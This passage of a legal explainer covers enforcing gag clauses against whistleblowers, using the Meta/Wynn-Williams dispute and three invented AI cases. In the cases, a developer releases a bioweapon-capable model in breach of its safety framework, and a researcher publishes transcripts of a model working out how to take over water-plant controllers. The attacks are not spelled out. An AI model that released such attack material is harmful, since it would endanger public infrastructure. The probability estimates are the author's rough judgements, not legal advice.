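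Under this approach, a court reviewing an award that enforces a gag clause would ask whether the *order to stay silent or pay* violates an explicit policy. An award that punishes an engineer for reporting a safety problem to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission clearly does, because a federal regulation forbids employers to use gag clauses against such reports. So does an award that punishes a covered employee for a report that California's section 1107.1 protects. An award against someone who went to the press would probably stand, because her defence depends on weighing interests under section 178 and the arbitrator has already weighed them.

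Florida's Act is explicit enough to meet the test, but it may not help an employee who relies on it if the arbitrator finds that the product isn't a public hazard. That is mostly a question of fact, so a court will rarely disagree with the finding, even if it looks wrong.

*Misco* and *Eastern* both involved union contracts. Since *Hall Street v Mattel* (2008), which treated the Federal Arbitration Act's list of grounds for setting aside an award as complete, some judges have doubted whether a separate public-policy exception still applies in other arbitrations. It is therefore safer for an employee to argue the public-policy issue fully before the arbitrator than to save it for a judge.

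Where a person lives can also help them resist an arbitration award. Wynn-Williams lives in Britain, and she points out in her complaint that Meta would have to enforce any award there. The treaty on foreign awards lets a country's courts refuse to enforce one that violates that country's own public policy. An arbitration clause also binds only those who agreed to it. For that reason, Meta's clause did not bind Macmillan, and such a clause should not bind a newspaper that uses Florida's Act to challenge someone else's gag clause in court.

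### What the company can still take

Winning on public policy grounds does not protect a speaker from every consequence of speaking. The table applies only where there is a final ruling that the clause is unenforceable against a particular disclosure.

| Sanction | Effect of the ruling | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction against speaking | The court refuses it | An earlier court order, until a judge lifts it; an order protecting trade secrets |
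| Damages for breach | The company recovers nothing for that disclosure | Damages for other disclosures, or for trade secrets |
| Fixed sum for each breach | The company can't collect it for that disclosure | The sum for breaches the ruling doesn't cover |
| Repayment of money paid for silence | The contractual duty to repay normally falls with the promise | A separate claim for restitution, which courts seldom allow |
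| Cancelled equity | The company loses its stated reason for cancelling | The employee may have to sue to get the equity back |
| Dismissal | None directly | The dismissal, unless a whistleblower law or a wrongful-discharge claim protects her |

Fixed sums probably frighten people most, because an employee can calculate them in advance. Meta is claiming $50,000 from Wynn-Williams for each violation of the nondisparagement clause, as well as other damages and her proceeds from book sales that it attributes to the breaches. At that rate, sixteen critical remarks would cost her $800,000, more than the $780,000 that Meta says it paid her. Meta has also asked the arbitrator for $1,500 for each alleged violation of the interim order at certain events, plus legal fees.

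She could challenge the $50,000 figure even if the clause is valid. Courts generally enforce a fixed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove, and refuse it if it is a penalty. A figure that is the same for a joke at dinner and a bestselling book doesn't look like an estimate of the loss. But if an arbitrator disagrees, courts will usually let that decision stand.

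An injunction needs more care than the other sanctions. Unenforceability is a defense to breach of contract, but in most courts someone who disobeys an injunction can't defend herself by showing that the judge should never have issued it. In *Walker v City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld contempt convictions on that basis against civil rights marchers who had defied an order that was constitutionally doubtful. An arbitrator can't jail anyone for contempt, but he can add penalties to his final award, which a court can turn into a judgment.

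If the company cancels an employee's equity, as OpenAI's old exit terms allowed, she has to sue to get it back. She may well win, but she has to pay for the case while the company keeps the equity. If the share plan also gives managers discretion over who may sell and when, they can punish her without mentioning the gag clause.

### Obeying terms that no court would enforce

Many employees obey their contracts and so never learn whether a court would enforce them. The best evidence comes from noncompetes. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) uses a 2014 survey of 11,505 American workers. Nearly one in five had a noncompete at the time, and noncompetes were common even in states such as California, whose courts won't enforce them.

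Workers with noncompetes were less likely to move to a competitor, whether or not their state enforced such terms. They searched for jobs and received offers at about the same rate as other workers, but were more likely to turn offers down. They often gave the noncompete as an important reason, even where it was unenforceable. Those who expected a lawsuit were more likely to decline. In the same survey, only about 10 per cent of workers negotiated over their noncompetes, and about a third first saw them after accepting the job.

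Prescott and Starr later tested whether information would help by telling some workers whether their state enforced noncompetes. This changed what people believed and what they said they would do, but many still treated an unenforceable noncompete as a factor in deciding whether to take a job. Some may have felt bound by a promise, and others may have feared the cost of defending a lawsuit, even one they would win.

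A survey can't prove that the contracts caused the behaviour, because workers who sign noncompetes may differ from those who don't. Changing jobs is also different from exposing a danger. An engineer who stays silent may leave other people at risk, which may trouble her more than losing a higher salary troubles a worker who declines a rival's offer. But she gains no money by speaking and usually risks more. Unenforceable gag clauses very likely still deter some people from speaking.

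Some evidence on gag clauses themselves comes from Glassdoor, a website where workers review their employers anonymously. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr compared reviews before and after California, Illinois and New Jersey restricted nondisclosure agreements about unlawful workplace conduct. Workers posted more negative information after the laws took effect. This gives some support to the case for clear statutes, though posting an anonymous review takes far less courage than signing a warning about a dangerous product.

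Wynn-Williams has described what it is like to obey an order while challenging it. "You begin, without ever meaning to, to censor yourself," she wrote in a *Guardian* essay that Wilkins (2026) quotes in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*. According to her motion, she has turned down countless invitations, including one to a gala in Los Angeles because the organisers planned to give every guest a copy of her book. The order's vagueness and the possible penalties led her to avoid more than it required.

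### Asking a court first

An employee who sues for a declaration before she speaks avoids some of this. If she wins, she knows the company can't recover damages or a fixed sum for the disclosure she described. *Baker* then helps her, because other states must respect a final judgment between her and the company even if their own courts would have enforced the clause. An employee in a state whose courts are likely to refuse enforcement therefore has a reason to sue there before the company sues elsewhere.

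She should ask the court to decide whether the company may cancel her equity or sue her for misappropriating trade secrets, because a declaration that the gag clause is void does not settle those questions. The declaration also covers only the facts she presented. If she described a summary for a regulator and then gives the full test report to a newspaper, she has no ruling on that disclosure. Nor can the declaration stop the company from dismissing her on some other ground.

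An arbitration clause may defeat the plan. The company can ask the judge to send the case to an arbitrator, and under *Buckeye* the judge will usually agree unless the employee separately challenges the arbitration clause. Wynn-Williams has therefore asked the court to declare both the nondisparagement and the arbitration provisions unenforceable, according to Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026). She also asked for a preliminary injunction so that she could speak while the case continues.

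Five months after she filed, she still could not speak about her book. That delay hurts an author, but her readers could still buy the book. An employee who knows of a danger that nobody else has disclosed can't rely on a publisher to reveal it while she waits. If people could be hurt within days, she should immediately tell an official or someone else who can act, which is the disclosure for which her defence is strongest, and let the court decide whether she may disclose it more widely.

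## Three AI disclosures judged step by step

The evaluator, the engineer and the researcher in these cases are invented, and so are their employers. Each case goes through the same eight questions:

1. What does the clause forbid, and does a carve-out cover the disclosure?
2. Which state's law governs the contract?
3. Does a statute void the clause?
4. If not, does the case for disclosure clearly outweigh the case for secrecy?
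5. What could the recipient do about the danger?
6. Did the employee disclose more than the warning required?
7. Does a judge or an arbitrator decide?
8. What can the company still take from the employee?

No court appears to have decided a case much like any of these, so the percentages are rough judgements.

### An evaluator writes to the attorney general

A safety evaluator in San Francisco tests models for an AI developer large enough that all of California's SB 53 applies to it. The developer has promised in its published safety framework not to release a model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons until an outside team has tested the safeguards. In her tests, a new model gives that level of help, and three weeks later her managers release it without the outside test. She writes to the state attorney general, giving the scores, the dates and the wording of the promise.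 She leaves out the prompts and the model's answers but offers to deliver them securely.

Her contract forbids her, without exception, to disclose anything non-public, and it specifies Delaware law. She had no lawyer when she signed, so she can void the choice of Delaware law under section 925 of California's Labor Code. Section 1107.1 then stops the developer from enforcing the gag clause against her letter, because her job of assessing this kind of risk makes her a covered employee and the attorney general is a permitted recipient. The developer may have broken the law just by using the clause, because section 1107.1, as FindLaw reproduces it, also forbids a developer to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a clause with no exception for such reports.

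She can say that the release creates a catastrophic risk or that the developer broke a promise SB 53 required it to keep, and she should say both. The broken promise is easier to show, since she only has to compare the framework with what happened. It also lets the attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, according to the National Law Review.

Alleging a violation also protects her from a trade-secret claim. The federal immunity, set out in govinfo's *Economic espionage*, covers a letter to an official only if it reports a suspected violation. A letter that reports a danger but no suspected violation could satisfy section 1107.1 and still fall outside the immunity. If sued for trade-secret theft, she could reasonably argue that the suit was retaliation, which section 1107.1 forbids, but this argument is untested.

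The developer's best argument is that companies deliberately set such thresholds low, to get a warning well before a model is dangerous. Crossing one doesn't show that the model could help anybody kill 50 people, and the managers may have thought their other safeguards were good enough. The developer can add that companies will write vaguer frameworks if every departure from one leads to a letter to the state. That may well be true, but it is an argument for changing the statute. The evaluator needs only reasonable cause for her belief, and the attorney general can ask the managers what they believed.

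She has about a 90 per cent chance of defeating the contract claim. A judge wouldn't need to weigh secrecy against disclosure. She would very probably win even if the judge did, because she told an official with the power to act and disclosed only what the official needed to start asking questions.

Keeping her job is less certain. If the developer fires her, she must show that the letter probably contributed to the decision. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief that stays in force during an appeal, and can award her attorney's fees if she wins. But the civil penalty for violating the whistleblower protections is $10,000, which the Institute for Law & AI calls meagre. That amount is trivial for a large developer, so her claim for lost pay and equity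 matters much more.

An arbitration clause would lower her chance on the contract claim only a little, to perhaps 85 per cent. An award that punished her for this letter would conflict with an explicit statute, which is about the best ground for asking a court to set it aside. The attorney general never agreed to arbitrate and can investigate regardless of what the arbitrator decides.

The result would reverse if she knew, when she wrote, that a software error had caused the high score and that the model had scored below the threshold on a corrected test. She would then have no reasonable cause for either allegation.

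The result would not reverse merely because she was a contractor, but her chance of winning might fall to 75 per cent. Section 1107.1 doesn't cover contractors, so she would have to rely on the common law, which strongly favours reports of suspected violations to officials. The federal trade-secret immunity expressly covers contractors. She also doesn't lose because she skipped the anonymous internal channel that a large developer must provide, since section 1107.1 doesn't require her to try it first.

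### An engineer breaks a settlement

An engineer in Tampa worked on an AI app that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes. He found that one version sometimes recommended far too much insulin after exercise. Eleven users had gone to the hospital, and the company had recorded every case as user error. The company fired him after he complained. He sued, and they settled. He received $150,000 and kept shares worth $400,000. In return, he promised to discuss the app's safety with nobody except government agencies. If he broke that promise, he would lose the shares and owe $50,000 for each breach.

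Two years later, about 3,000 people still use that version. The engineer tells a journalist the version number, how many users went to hospital and when the overdoses happen. He speaks from memory, names no patients and hands over no files.

The carve-out doesn't cover a journalist, so he has broken his promise. The settlement names Florida law, and he relies on subsection (4) of the Sunshine in Litigation Act, which voids contract terms that conceal a public hazard. An app is a product, or at least an instrumentality, and an insulin overdose is a physical injury, unlike the financial harm in *Stivers*. Subsection (4) also covers information that people could use to protect themselves, such as the version number, which a user can look up on her phone.

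The company's best argument will be that he can't prove the app hurt anyone. People with diabetes sometimes have dangerously low blood sugar whatever method they use, so some of the 3,000 users would have gone to hospital anyway. He may need the company's records to answer this argument.

The argument that calling this app a public hazard would make every syringe one too is weaker, because everyone knows that too much insulin is dangerous, but almost nobody knows that this version of the app recommends too much. His lawyer should still ask for a ruling only on the three facts he disclosed, because under *Hall-Edwards* a judge can't declare the whole app a hazard.

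If the Act didn't apply, his case would be harder. He knew exactly what he was being paid to hide, and he could have told the FDA, which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, without breaking his promise. A judge weighing the interests might still side with him because people are in danger now and the company mislabelled the injuries, but the decision would be close.

There is about a 75 per cent chance that a Florida court would refuse to enforce his promise. But he would probably lose if the company had replaced the faulty version on every phone before he spoke. The app would no longer be likely to cause that injury, and at common law he would have little to outweigh the fact that he took the money.

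### What the interview could cost him

The engineer can't tell from a 75 per cent chance of winning alone whether he can afford the interview. A simple estimate of his expected loss is the chance that the company acts against him multiplied by his average loss if it does. That average is his legal costs, plus the chance of defeat multiplied by the amount at stake.

| Assumption | In court | In arbitration |
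|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company sues or cancels his shares | 40% | 60% |
| His legal costs if it does | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance that he then loses | 25% | 50% |
| Shares and one fixed sum | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Expected loss | $105,000 | $195,000 |

In court, his expected loss is 0.4 × ($150,000 + 0.25 × $450,000) = $105,000. Legal costs, which he pays even if he wins, account for $60,000 of this. If a newspaper or a charity paid his lawyers, his expected loss would fall to $45,000. He might therefore do better to look for someone to pay for his defence than for a slightly stronger legal argument.

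His actual loss could be far from the average. On these figures he has a 60 per cent chance of losing nothing, a 30 per cent chance of winning but paying $150,000 in costs, and a 10 per cent chance of losing $600,000. Someone with savings and no children may reasonably accept that risk even if another person with the same expected loss can't.

The figures also depend on how the company counts breaches, and the table assumes only one. If the company persuaded the court that ten separate remarks were ten breaches, the fixed sums would come to $500,000 and his expected loss would rise to $150,000 in court, or $330,000 in arbitration. This worry is realistic because Meta is claiming the same $50,000 per breach from Sarah Wynn-Williams, along with compensatory and punitive damages, as PPC Land's *Meta faces federal suit over $50,000 per speech gag* reports. Her lawsuit alleges that company representatives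 have attended her public appearances and photographed her (Ortutay, 2026, *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year*). If a company is that determined, the 40 per cent figure is too low.

Telling the FDA would be far cheaper. The carve-out covers it, so suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the company acts and, if it does, a 5 per cent chance that he loses. With the same costs and stakes as in court, his expected loss is less than $9,000. He should probably start with the FDA and go to the journalist only if it does nothing, unless users are in too much immediate danger to wait for an agency.

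### The engineer before an arbitrator

If the settlement has an arbitration clause, the arbitrator should apply the Act just as a judge would, but the engineer's chance of winning falls to about 50 per cent. It falls mainly because a mistake about whether the app injured anyone would be almost impossible to correct. The figure is partly a guess, since nobody has measured how arbitrators treat public hazards.

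An emergency arbitrator might also silence him before anyone has looked at the hospital cases. An interim order can forbid more than the contract did. In her motion, Wynn-Williams points out that her severance agreement protected good-faith opinions she gave in later jobs, and argues that the order dropped that protection and extended the ban to her lawyers.

Suppose the arbitrator then finds that the app is a public hazard but enforces the promise anyway, because the engineer took the money. Some courts will set aside an award for "manifest disregard" of the law, which Bracewell (2026) describes as intentionally ignoring a clear, applicable law that the arbitrator knew about. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit used this doctrine to throw out an award in a dispute over contest rules (Troutman, 2026). The Supreme Court declined in January 2026 to decide whether the doctrine is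 valid.

The engineer couldn't benefit from it, because the federal appeals court that covers Florida held in *Frazier v CitiFinancial* (2010) that neither manifest disregard of the law nor public policy is a ground for setting aside an arbitration award. He would have to rely on one of the narrow grounds listed in the Federal Arbitration Act, and an arbitrator's misapplying a statute doesn't obviously fit any of them.

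The journalist's newspaper has a better option, since it never agreed to arbitrate and can ask a court to declare the promise void. A declaration wouldn't automatically bind the arbitrator, but he would find it awkward to ignore. The newspaper would also have to persuade the judge not to wait for the arbitration to finish.

### A researcher posts the transcripts

A researcher in Miami tests an unreleased model that works out how to take over a pump controller used in many water-treatment plants. She asks her managers to warn the manufacturer. They tell her the lawyers are considering it. Six weeks later she posts forty pages of test transcripts on a public website, including the working attack. Nobody is known to have used the attack.

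Her contract specifies Florida law and forbids her to disclose test results, except in reports to government agencies. Florida's Act is the most generous statute for someone who goes public, but it applies only to hazards that have already caused injury, and the model has caused none. She could argue that the hazard is the controller rather than the model, because a security flaw is a condition of a product, but that would help only if the flaw had already hurt somebody. California's section 1107.1 would not protect her even if she worked in California, because it doesn't cover disclosures to the public.

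She therefore needs the common-law defence. Her best argument is that the plants were in danger whether or not she spoke. Other developers' models might find the same flaw within months, her managers had done nothing for six weeks, and publicity would force the manufacturer to act. A judge should take the managers' delay seriously, since they knew of a danger to drinking water and let their lawyers delay a response.

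The company's stronger reply is that her post gave attackers a working method on the same day the plants first heard of the problem. She could have phoned the manufacturer, which was able to fix the controller. She could also have told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that coordinates such warnings, without breaking her contract. Secrecy protects the public here until the plants have installed a fix, and that counts heavily in favour of enforcement.

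The company has about a 90 per cent chance of winning on the transcripts. A sensible judge would separate them from the rest of the post, order her to take them down and leave her liable for any loss they caused. The judge would refuse a remedy for the plain statement that the model could take over the controller and the company had warned nobody. An order would do little about copies other people had already made.

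She also faces legal risk outside the contract. The federal trade-secret immunity doesn't cover a public post, and the transcripts may reveal how the company tests its models, which competitors would like to know. Criminal liability is less likely but worth a lawyer's attention. The federal offence of stealing trade secrets, which carries up to ten years in prison, requires an intent to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. Someone who posts a warning without being paid has a good argument that she had no such intent. Economic espionage, a separate offence, carries up to fifteen years and requires no economic motive. It covers anyone who takes or transmits a trade secret without authority, intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors would have difficulty proving that intent or knowledge in the case of a public warning,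 though less if she had written that hostile states would find the attack useful.

She would probably lose in court too, so arbitration barely changes her prospects. Its speed, which hurts the engineer, might do some good here, because an emergency order could remove the attack from her website within days.

A different post would probably have reversed the result. If she had published two paragraphs saying what the model could do, which controller was affected and that nobody had warned the plants, she would have had perhaps a 60 per cent chance of winning. The company would still have argued that she should have used the carve-out. Naming the controller would also have given attackers a hint, but the plants could have disconnected it from the internet that afternoon.

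If someone had already used the model to injure people by poisoning a town's water, the Act would apply. Subsection (4) has no exception for details that help attackers, so read literally, it would void her promise even for the working attack. A judge would probably avoid that result by applying, by analogy, subsection (7)'s limit on how much a court may release, although her transcripts are already public.

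### Mistakes the cases expose

The most serious mistake is to treat a void clause as complete protection. Suppose the engineer had also given the journalist the app's dosing formula to prove his point. The company could drop its contract claim and sue him under the federal trade-secret statute. He would have no immunity from that claim, and the facts would make him much less sympathetic.

He could have shown the formula to his own lawyer first, because the federal immunity also covers telling a lawyer in confidence about a suspected violation. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a 2018 decision involving a dismissed manager who had sued her employer for discrimination. The employer accused her of keeping trade secrets and passing them to her lawyer, but a federal court in Pennsylvania held that the immunity covered what she gave him.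 A lawyer can also work out which facts a journalist needs, usually far fewer than the client expects.

How an employee got a document can matter as much as where she sends it. The immunity expressly doesn't excuse unlawful access. If the evaluator had used a colleague's password to find the managers' emails about the release, her letter to the attorney general might still be protected, but the company could take legal action against her for the login. She was safer because she used only scores from her own tests.

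People also read the gag clause closely and skip the arbitration clause a few pages later. That clause nearly doubles the engineer's expected loss, so it matters more to him than almost anything in the promise itself. The company wanted his silence, which gave him some bargaining power when he settled. He could have asked for a court to decide disputes and for a cap on the fixed sums, and might have got both by accepting a slightly smaller payment. The evaluator, who signed a standard contract on her first day, probably had no such chance.

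The researcher was wrong to publish everything so that people would believe her. She was right that a bare warning is easy to dismiss, but she could have given the transcripts to the manufacturer and the agency and told the public she had done so. Anyone who doubted her could then have asked the manufacturer whether the attack worked.
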